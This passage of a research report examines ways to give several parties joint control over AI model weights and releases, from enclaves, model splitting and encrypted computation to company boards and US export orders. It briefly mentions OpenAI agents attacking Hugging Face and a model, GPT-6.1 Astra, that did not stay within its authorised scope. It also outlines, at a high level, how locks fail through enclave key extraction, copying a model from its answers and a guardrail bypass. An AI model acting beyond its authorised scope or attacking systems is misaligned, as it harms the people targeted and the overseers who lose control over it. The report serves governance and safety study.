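| Answering requests, well-configured software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, 229-billion-parameter model | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests, same model | 8 | About 3% |
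| Training | 8 | 10–13% |
| Answering requests, unmodified software in a slow mode | 1 | 35–39% |

The protection hardly slows the calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the commands that the main processor sends to the AI chip and the data that AI chips send each other. In one test, each step of generating text needed about 181 commands. Protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when the software bundled them into one. Protection slows training more because the chips exchange far more data.

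Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, although they note that NVIDIA reports a similar result for answering requests. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips across many servers, so the overhead of protecting a whole training run could differ considerably from 10–13%.

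### Splitting the model

Alder and Birch could instead each hold part of the weights. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether two parties could train a model together so that every use and every training step needed both. A neural network consists of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one before. Alder could hold the first layer and Birch the rest. To answer a request, Alder runs the input through its layer and sends the resulting numbers to Birch, which completes the calculation. In training, Birch also works out how its layers should change and sends back the corrections Alder needs for its layer.

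Either company can stop the model at any time by withdrawing. Splitting adds almost no computation, but the companies must exchange data for every token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer. If each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 10 seconds longer.

Its protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing part, a problem Martic and colleagues call model completion. They measure its difficulty as the cost of restoring a given level of performance, divided by the cost of reaching that level in the original training. A value of 1 means the missing part gives full protection, because completing the model costs as much as training it from scratch. They assume a strong attacker who has every weight except the other party's, along with all the training data or the full training environment.

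"Scaling shared model governance via model splitting" measures how much retraining an attacker would need to restore a model with some of its weights missing. In two image classifiers and several game-playing systems, part of each trained network (usually one layer) was replaced with fresh values, and the network was retrained. Restoring full performance took about 40% as much training as the original in many settings, though reaching slightly worse performance often took much less. The type and position of the missing weights mattered more than their number, which made little difference. The game-playing systems were harder to restore because, without the missing layer, they could no longer generate the skilled play from which they had learned. Restoring them became much easier when the attacker had a record of that play.

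If a model cost $500 million to train, 40% would be $200 million, which a large company or a state might pay. The cost could be lower, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining and expected much faster ones to exist, and because an attacker might have kept the numbers that the other party sent during normal use. Frontier language models are far larger than the models in these experiments, and they contain shortcuts between layers like those in one of the image classifiers, which regained most of its performance with less retraining than the classifier without shortcuts. The 40% figure is therefore weak support for relying on splitting to protect a language model.

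Splitting also works poorly with a 2-of-3 rule. The model could be cut into three parts and each holder given two, so that any two holders have all three parts between them. But each holder would then need to rebuild only a third of the model to use it alone. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little research on splitting for shared control, and asked for further proofs of concept.

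### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation divides every weight into random-looking shares, and the holders calculate with the shares without putting the weights together. Suppose one weight is 5, again modulo 17. Alder holds 12 and Birch holds 10, because 22 leaves a remainder of 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 2 that both know, Alder doubles its share to get 24, which leaves 7, and Birch doubles its share to get 20, which leaves 3. Their results add up to 10, which is 2 × 5, and neither company needed to know the weight to calculate it. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

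Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Alder could run the encrypted model on its own machines, but the answers would be encrypted too. If the companies split the decryption key, Alder would need Birch's help to read each answer.

Both methods are attractive because the holders don't have to trust a chip maker. Homomorphic encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. According to Martic and colleagues, multi-party computation can protect the numbers perfectly as long as three or more parties take part and do not collude.

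Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are both much slower than enclaves. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the computing overhead per multiplication at more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. Reuel and colleagues, drawing on work from 2019 to 2023, give a slowdown of about 100 times for the best encrypted deep learning. At that rate, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, also considered both methods impractical for wide adoption. These figures are older than the enclave measurements, and later methods may have narrowed the gap, but a method that is 100 times slower would have to become nearly 100 times faster to match the 1–3% loss from enclaves. The holders could still use encrypted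 computation for small tasks, such as restoring a key or running a single layer.

### Chips that encrypt whatever leaves them

Enclaves on current chips mainly protect customers from the company that hosts their data. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that would also resist attacks by their own owner, even a state. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that controls all data going in and out. This processor could encrypt weights before they leave, so that only certain other chips can use them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would erase its secrets and disable itself by blowing microscopic fuses.

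*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a form of model locking that would use such chips and still let the developer train and test the model freely. The oversight body's decryption key could be shared among several parties, who would have to authorise a release together. The developer would then have no readable copy to publish, and the overseers would not need to host the model.

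Whoever controls the second processor's software also controls the lock. Petrie and colleagues would let the chip accept an update only if k of n authorised parties had signed it. The chip might also stop working unless it received an update every three months or so. The signatories could then halt it by refusing to sign, or demand ever stricter rules. To limit that power, the owner could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips may work together. A later overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), leaves open who should set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. It suggests that chips could require several states' approval for a large training run.

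The technology was still immature when these proposals appeared. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a coordinated research effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues were also testing a simple version made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, though they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Reuel and colleagues note that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. AI chips are especially difficult to seal because cooling and very fast data connections have to pass through the enclosure.

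Replacing existing chips would take years as well. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that building the mechanism into all leading designs would take one to four years. They estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, bringing the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also treat chips without the mechanism as an obstacle. Adding a device to existing chips, for example in place of the network card, would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily. A firmware update would be faster still, but would rely on whatever security the chip already has.

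Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about add-on devices and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives one to five years for model locking, citing Scher and Thiergart, but their matching estimate seems to concern keeping weights inside one data centre, which does not require new chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would find a cost increase of 1–2% significant in normal circumstances, or 5% if regulation required the chips. These figures are design targets, not measurements.

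### Which lock covers which action

The table assumes that each lock works as its designers intend.

| Method | Can one holder take away usable weights? | Can one holder run the model? | When must the others act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person access | No | Yes, through the normal service | At each request for the weights |
| Secret-shared decryption key | Not until the first opening | Not until the first opening | Once |
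| Enclave with signatures | No | No | At the start and at each renewal |
| Model splitting | Only its own part | No | For every token |
| Multi-party computation | No | No | Throughout every calculation |
| Homomorphic encryption with a shared key | Only in encrypted form | Yes, but it cannot read the answers | For every answer |
| Model locking on chips | Only in encrypted form | Yes, on approved chips | When the model is to run elsewhere |

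A lock on running the weights would have let a second holder stop the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, if that holder had noticed what the agents were doing. A lock only on moving the weights would not have stopped them.

Whether and how quickly a holder can withdraw consent depends on how often it must act. If Alder and Birch have restored a secret-shared key outside an enclave, Birch cannot take back its consent. If they have split the model, Birch can withdraw at any time, but a fault in its data centre also stops the service. An enclave with approvals that last a week, for instance, keeps running through a short outage, and a holder who wants to end the arrangement waits at most a week.

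### Where the locks can fail

Someone with physical control of a machine can attack an enclave in far more ways than someone who can reach it only over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server to extract secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the other holder would then send its share to that machine. If the machines are in Alder's data centre, Birch would therefore need its own staff or cameras there, or a neutral party would need to host the machines instead. The host can still switch off the machines, so each company should also keep a copy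 of the encrypted weights elsewhere.

Encryption does not protect the weights from holders who act together. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two can decrypt the weights without telling the third. A government can also order two holders in its territory to hand over their shares. Placing the holders in different jurisdictions reduces this risk, but may make it harder for a court or regulator to obtain the model for a legitimate reason.

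A holder can also get around the lock by training a similar model on the locked model's answers. Reuel and colleagues list attacks that use a model's answers to copy or partly reconstruct it. The imitation may be weaker, but the lock does not cover it, so its owner can publish it without the other holder's consent. Limits on the number of requests and the detail in each answer slow this down, but they are hard to impose on a co-holder that uses the model heavily for its own business. Alder and Birch would need to agree by contract whether either may train other models on the answers, and to keep records of use that both can inspect.

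### Checking that no other copy exists

A lock protects only the copy that the holders apply it to. If Alder made another copy beforehand, it can use that one without Birch's key, and nobody can detect the other copy by examining the locked one. Developers also save intermediate versions during training, and the last few may be almost as capable as the final model. They keep backups and make compressed versions that are cheaper to run. The companies would need an inventory of all these files.

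Alder might even lock up a weaker model and keep the better one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a check for a similar problem that arises when two countries test each other's models. Both countries approve the test program, which runs in an enclave so that neither reveals its secrets, and the enclave confirms that the weights being tested are the ones the developer trained or deployed. Birch could use this check to confirm that it shares control of the right model, but not that it shares control of every copy.

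Birch gets the best evidence if the lock is in place before training starts. If readable weights have existed only inside enclaves or locked chips, and both companies approved all the code that ran there, Birch can check those machines' records to see whether any code could have written out a copy. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working in 2025 on credible records of how a model was trained. But such records are only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs them, and they do not cover a second training run on machines that Alder never declared.

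If Alder trained the model before Birch joined, there is no such record. Alder can let inspectors in, delete files in front of them and agree to a large penalty if a copy turns up, but it cannot prove that it deleted everything. The two companies can gradually make a hidden copy less valuable by training the model further under a joint lock, but this does little for Birch if the old version was already dangerous.

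Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to know about every running copy of a model is to confine its weights to a few monitored locations that are secure even against the operator. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to five years. An alternative is to encrypt the weights for particular chips, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. They also mention a speculative design in which one layer of the model runs only in a monitored data centre, so that nobody can use the rest unnoticed. Like model splitting, this fails if someone can rebuild the missing layer.

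A limit on outgoing data makes confinement easier to enforce. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is a terabyte. If a data centre may send out only 0.1 megabytes per second, copying the whole model takes about 116 days, yet the same connection carries roughly 17,000 words of text per second. A service with millions of users would need a much higher limit, and at 10 megabytes per second, for example, copying the model takes a little over a day. Compression would shorten these times, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

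Inspectors can also look for the computation used to run a model instead of its files, since a hidden copy is of little use until it runs. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that record what their chips do, while inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check it. They think restricting every chip capable of running a particular model might be possible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than about 64 of the most advanced chips, but infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. Monitoring chips also does not stop a holder from publishing the weights, because uploading a file requires no AI chips.

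Some of the most practical checks rely on people. Making and hiding a copy of a frontier model would probably involve several employees, any of whom could report it. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year, and argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Alder and Birch could let each other's auditors question engineers in private, and could promise not to punish anyone who reports a copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that overseers could check public releases for locked models. This would catch a holder who published one, but only after others could have downloaded the weights.

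## Shared release decisions inside and between AI companies

Two companies can share a release decision without any lock on the weights by agreeing that a joint committee must review a model before either company puts it into service. Microsoft and OpenAI made such an agreement in 2021. Inside a single company, a committee of directors or a designated officer can do this review. These arrangements are easy to set up, and some have existed for years, so they provide some record of what happens when one party does not want to wait.

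### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built them into its own products, such as the Bing search engine, so either company could be the first to release a new model to the public. Microsoft (2023) described their joint Deployment Safety Board in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one triggered a review before its first release or its later deployment in a product.

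Staff prepared documents for the board on how both companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's capabilities. The companies used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each product itself, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

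The statement does not name the board's members, give the number from each company, or explain what happened if the two sides disagreed. Microsoft called the process a review, while journalists and former OpenAI staff have since described it as approval or clearance. If they are right, the board could withhold consent. But no technical lock enforced its decisions, and Microsoft had reportedly gone ahead without a board decision the year before it issued the statement.

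### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, before OpenAI had announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India without telling them. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft proceeded without the joint board's clearance.

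Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had. As Madhyamam reports it, Microsoft confirmed the tests but not that they lacked clearance.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the same sequence of events when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to AIChief, she thought the model posed no significant risk but wanted reliable safety processes before the technology became more powerful.

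Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and the director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. Madhyamam quotes a researcher, Jacob Hilton, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests the breach had few consequences.

If deployment required the board's consent, the default without it should have been no deployment. But Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to run it in, so that default held only as long as Microsoft chose to respect it. An enclave that required both companies' signatures would not have run the model on Bing's servers without them.

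The harm from a bypass depends on which models skip the review. In the earlier example, where each company wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models, two independent keys let 4% of them through. If one in ten unsafe models, chosen at random, skipped the other company's review, the rate would rise only to 5.6%. But a company is most tempted to skip the review when it expects a refusal. If it skipped the review in exactly the cases where the other company would refuse, the rate would return to 20%, the same as with one key.

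### Disputed approvals

In Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. It is unclear from the summary whether the joint board had rejected the other two, which would be a rare recorded refusal, or had not yet decided.

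Altman also allegedly wanted to exempt a new model from review. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The article describes an internal board that reviewed models before release, which may or may not be the joint board.

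According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's evidence, as reported, supports the claim about a false statement but does not show that any model skipped the review.

Molo put his version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true. But Schizer did identify the right test for a bypass, because one safe result does not make the next unreviewed release any safer.

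The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original form, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or what the joint board had approved. The accusations also warrant care because Musk owns a competing AI company, and the compilers of the memos behind the *New Yorker* investigation included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded their own AI companies (Semafor, 2026, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*).

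It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents the company's current process for assessing risks, does not mention the board. The framework deals mainly with legal obligations and refers readers to another document for more on deployment decisions, so the omission is not conclusive. But if OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent before a release, the framework would have been an obvious place to record it.

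### A veto that can block a precaution

Microsoft reportedly held another key, which could have worked against safety. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) safely before OpenAI did. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes show that this "merge and assist" clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

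If this account, which comes from one participant's notes, is accurate, the investor could block a step OpenAI had designed as a safeguard. The India test suggests that OpenAI could not stop Microsoft from deploying a model early. The same problem arises when shutting down a model, so partners have to check how every veto in their contracts, including those in the financial terms, would affect attempts to stop or slow a model.

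### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a second key holder is its Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Altman left the committee that year.

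OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Committee members also receive regular technical assessments and reports on how released models behave, and they can talk to the company's safety and security teams. They reviewed the tests of the o1 model before its launch.

OpenAI gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves open whether the four members can impose a delay alone. Kolter described the power more mildly in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), saying the committee could "request delays of model releases".

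Even a firm power to delay a release differs from a requirement of consent. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises him, and the board can reverse his decision. A release he approves goes ahead unless the directors step in. If they hear about it too late or receive a misleading briefing, their silence has the same effect as approval, whereas a true dual-key rule would block the release until they consented.

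According to Fortune (2024), former OpenAI director Helen Toner said the board learned from Twitter about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the company's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them. In November 2023 they used their strongest power and dismissed him as chief executive. Employees and executives objected, Altman returned within days, and McCauley and Toner left the board. The power to dismiss a chief executive is a poor substitute for power over a single release, because using it endangers the whole company and directors will hesitate to do that over one model.

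### The terms agreed with the attorneys general

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. Their conditions strengthened the committee. Under California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, Fortune reports, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permitted the release.

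Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Those powers had rested on a promise, though, and the agreements brought them closer to an enforceable right.

They did less for its independence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the company's compliance after a year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a nonprofit-only director. The site concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but did not fulfill its purpose.

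A board normally appoints and can replace the members of its committees. If that holds here, the nine directors who also oversee the company can outvote the other two on who sits on the safety committee. In 2025, the committee's three members other than Kolter were also on the company's board. They have to weigh investors' interests in one role and the nonprofit's mission in the other, and these can conflict at a launch, though this does not mean that they would approve a dangerous model.

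The committee's role in setting the rules is also uncertain. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would approve a new framework with launch criteria. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department oversees updates, and the committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary receive material updates "for oversight". The two frameworks may be different documents with different procedures. If the launch criteria came under the same "for oversight" wording, management could change the standard the committee uses to judge a release without the committee's approval.

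The framework covers models that OpenAI deploys to customers, but it covers internal use only in some cases involving a model getting around oversight. A committee focused on launches may therefore learn of an internal incident like the attack on Hugging Face only after the damage is done. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its access controls for unreleased weights, but that is a safeguard against theft.

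### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safeguards for more capable models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for deployment. The officer is a member of staff, so the chief executive shared the decision with a subordinate. Before deployment, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy gave neither body a veto. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier commitment to pause, so these roles may have changed.

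The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors but has no power over individual releases. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. They can appoint and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

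Anthropic's trustees are thus more independent of management than the members of OpenAI's committee, but they have less direct control over releases. If they objected to a launch, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them to overrule the chief executive. That could take much longer than the launch itself. The trustees probably influence releases through the directors they appoint beforehand, since a director who expects to answer to the trust may ask harder questions about a model.

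### Recorded refusals and GPT-6.1 Astra

There is little public evidence that any of these bodies has refused a release. Apart from the two GPT-4 enhancements, which the joint board may have rejected, the accounts above describe reviews that companies completed or evaded. In his 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

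A committee with no recorded refusals may still influence releases. Managers may fix a problem before the committee sees it, or quietly withdraw a model when they expect an objection. But outsiders cannot distinguish such a committee from one with no influence. A company could remove much of the doubt by publishing, perhaps a year later, how many releases its committee had approved, delayed and refused.

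In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. It is unclear who made the decision. If Altman or his deputies did, a single key holder refused a release, which any cautious developer can do. If the committee imposed it against management's wishes, it would be the best evidence so far that an internal second key can work.

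### A veto over military transfer

The bodies described so far mostly consist of executives and directors. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving researchers, their institutions and the communities that military AI is most likely to harm a veto over the transfer and deployment of research. They could use it only for reasons fixed in advance, such as credible signs that a military will adopt the work, surveillance of marginalised groups, and violations of international law. A committee would make the decisions and allow appeals, and nobody could punish its members for a refusal.

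Sahoo and colleagues think that existing institutions could set this up without a new treaty or government body. Universities could use their licences to bar companies from passing the technology to third parties without review, and to require them to report how they use it and admit auditors. Funders could make grants conditional on a veto committee. One sample clause would require the committee to include at least two academics, one expert on ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect, and would require the institution to keep public records of decisions. Websites that host models could attach machine-readable conditions or require additional authorisation before anyone deploys a model.

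The proposal is inconsistent about publication. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not restrict inquiry or publication, yet their sample grant condition requires the committee's review before publication or licensing. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because publishing the weights makes them available to every military at once. Exempting publication from the veto would leave out the most permanent kind of transfer, but including it would restrict far more than military use.

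The best precedent Sahoo and colleagues offer is the ethics committee that reviews medical research on human subjects. In the United States, researchers cannot begin such a study without the committee's approval, and an institution that fails to maintain a working committee can lose federal funding. The committee acts before harm occurs, and its refusal is binding. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that these committees vary in quality, that institutions can capture them, and that they have no authority over what others do with published findings. The last problem also applies to military use of a released model.

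An appendix contains a simple mathematical model of why ethics reviews fail without a veto. In the model, n organisations handle a piece of research in turn, each carries 1/n of the responsibility, and every additional link makes coordination less likely. The enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n − 1)/n, where α is the probability of coordination at each link. With the default values of six organisations and an α of 0.95, this is about 13%. The model also includes competition, which reduces voluntary restraint to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

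Sahoo and colleagues, however, model the case with a veto by setting enforceable responsibility to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. Because this assumes that the veto works, the model illustrates their diagnosis but provides no evidence for the remedy. They call for studies of real veto decisions.

Enforcement would be difficult. A university may not discover that a licensee has passed a model on, and it loses income if companies choose a less restrictive supplier. The veto would be most useful where the university still hosts the model or has not yet delivered it, because it can then withhold access instead of suing.

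### Independence and inside knowledge

An internal key holder usually depends on the company for its position and its information. Defenders of internal control reply that outsiders learn too little, too late. A letter by three safety researchers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, bears on both arguments. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote it in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about those risks. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

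The letter also warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the case as evidence that self-policing is dangerous, though he works with AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the case shows how exposed an employee with a key would be, because the company could get around a refusal by dismissing the key holder.

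The earlier incidents support the claim that insiders know first. Someone at OpenAI knew enough about the India test to advise against it, while the directors learned of it only afterwards. Staff also knew that ChatGPT was about to launch when the board did not. Their knowledge did not prevent either release, because they could not stop it themselves and people with more authority did not know about it beforehand. Insiders' early knowledge is therefore a good reason to give key holders access to them, but a weaker reason to choose key holders from among them.

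An outside holder could get much of this knowledge if safety staff had the right to brief it without management present and the company could not punish them for doing so. The holder would also need to run its own tests, since leadership can brief it only on what they have noticed and chosen to share. Kolter's right to observe board meetings helps, but it gives him only the information that the company's directors receive, which was too little under earlier boards.

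Each outsider who learns a model's weaknesses could leak them, and a part-time committee cannot follow daily decisions. Insiders can more easily act within hours. A company could therefore allow a senior safety employee to stop a launch at once and require an outside keyholder's consent before it resumes. The employee could then act without first persuading the chief executive, who could not end the delay by replacing the employee.

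## Government approval as a second key

A government is an obvious candidate to hold the second key because a company cannot dismiss it or decline to renew its contract. By 2026 the US Congress had passed no law requiring approval for the release of an AI model, but that June the executive branch forced one company to switch off its best models and persuaded another to postpone a launch. It relied on a voluntary preview scheme, an old power over exports, and the companies' preference for negotiating over suing.

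### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, describes the order as a response to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April.

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could volunteer such a model for inspection. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, the developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before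 releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with officials. The IAPP reports that an unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days.

A developer could ignore all of this without breaking the law. Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement by order without authority from an existing or new statute. But under the order's general provisions, agencies kept every power that other laws gave them. The order also gave nobody a right that a court would enforce against the government, so a company could not rely on section 3 if an agency used one of those powers.

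### The export order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department did that ten days later. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, alongside a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Mondaq (2026), which carries law-firm commentary, describes Fable as essentially Mythos with added guardrails. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around those guardrails, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the government acted within about a day.

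On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fortune reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The Atlantic Council explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its less powerful models stayed online.

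Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department has restricted exports of sensitive software such as encryption tools for decades. Under its "deemed-export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product without a public rule. Mondaq calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

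Rasser considers the legal basis shaky. He cites a Harvard Law Review analysis, according to which the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

Even on the government's reading, the law let it require a licence only for foreign nationals. Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Anthropic negotiated instead of asking a court to decide whether the order was valid. The default favoured the government in the meantime, because there was no access without a licence. Anthropic lost business every day, while the delay did very little harm to the department.

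On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In exchange for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

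### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited its next release without waiting for such a letter. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI described this as a request, and no licensing law obliged it to agree. But it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and Lutnick could have tried to use the same power again. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner calls the export order an implicit threat to all future frontier models.

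It is unclear how much control officials had over individual customers. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which may mean only that officials knew who the partners were. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, describes the partners as entities "vetted by the federal government", which suggests that officials could have rejected a partner.

The evidence is stronger that officials controlled the date of the general launch. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release. OpenAI had said at the outset that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but it kept to the limited preview until then.

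The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) appeared on the day of the preview. Its author had called the executive order a disguised preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The two cases show that the government could delay a release, but not that it reviewed every frontier model.

### A framework that stayed secret

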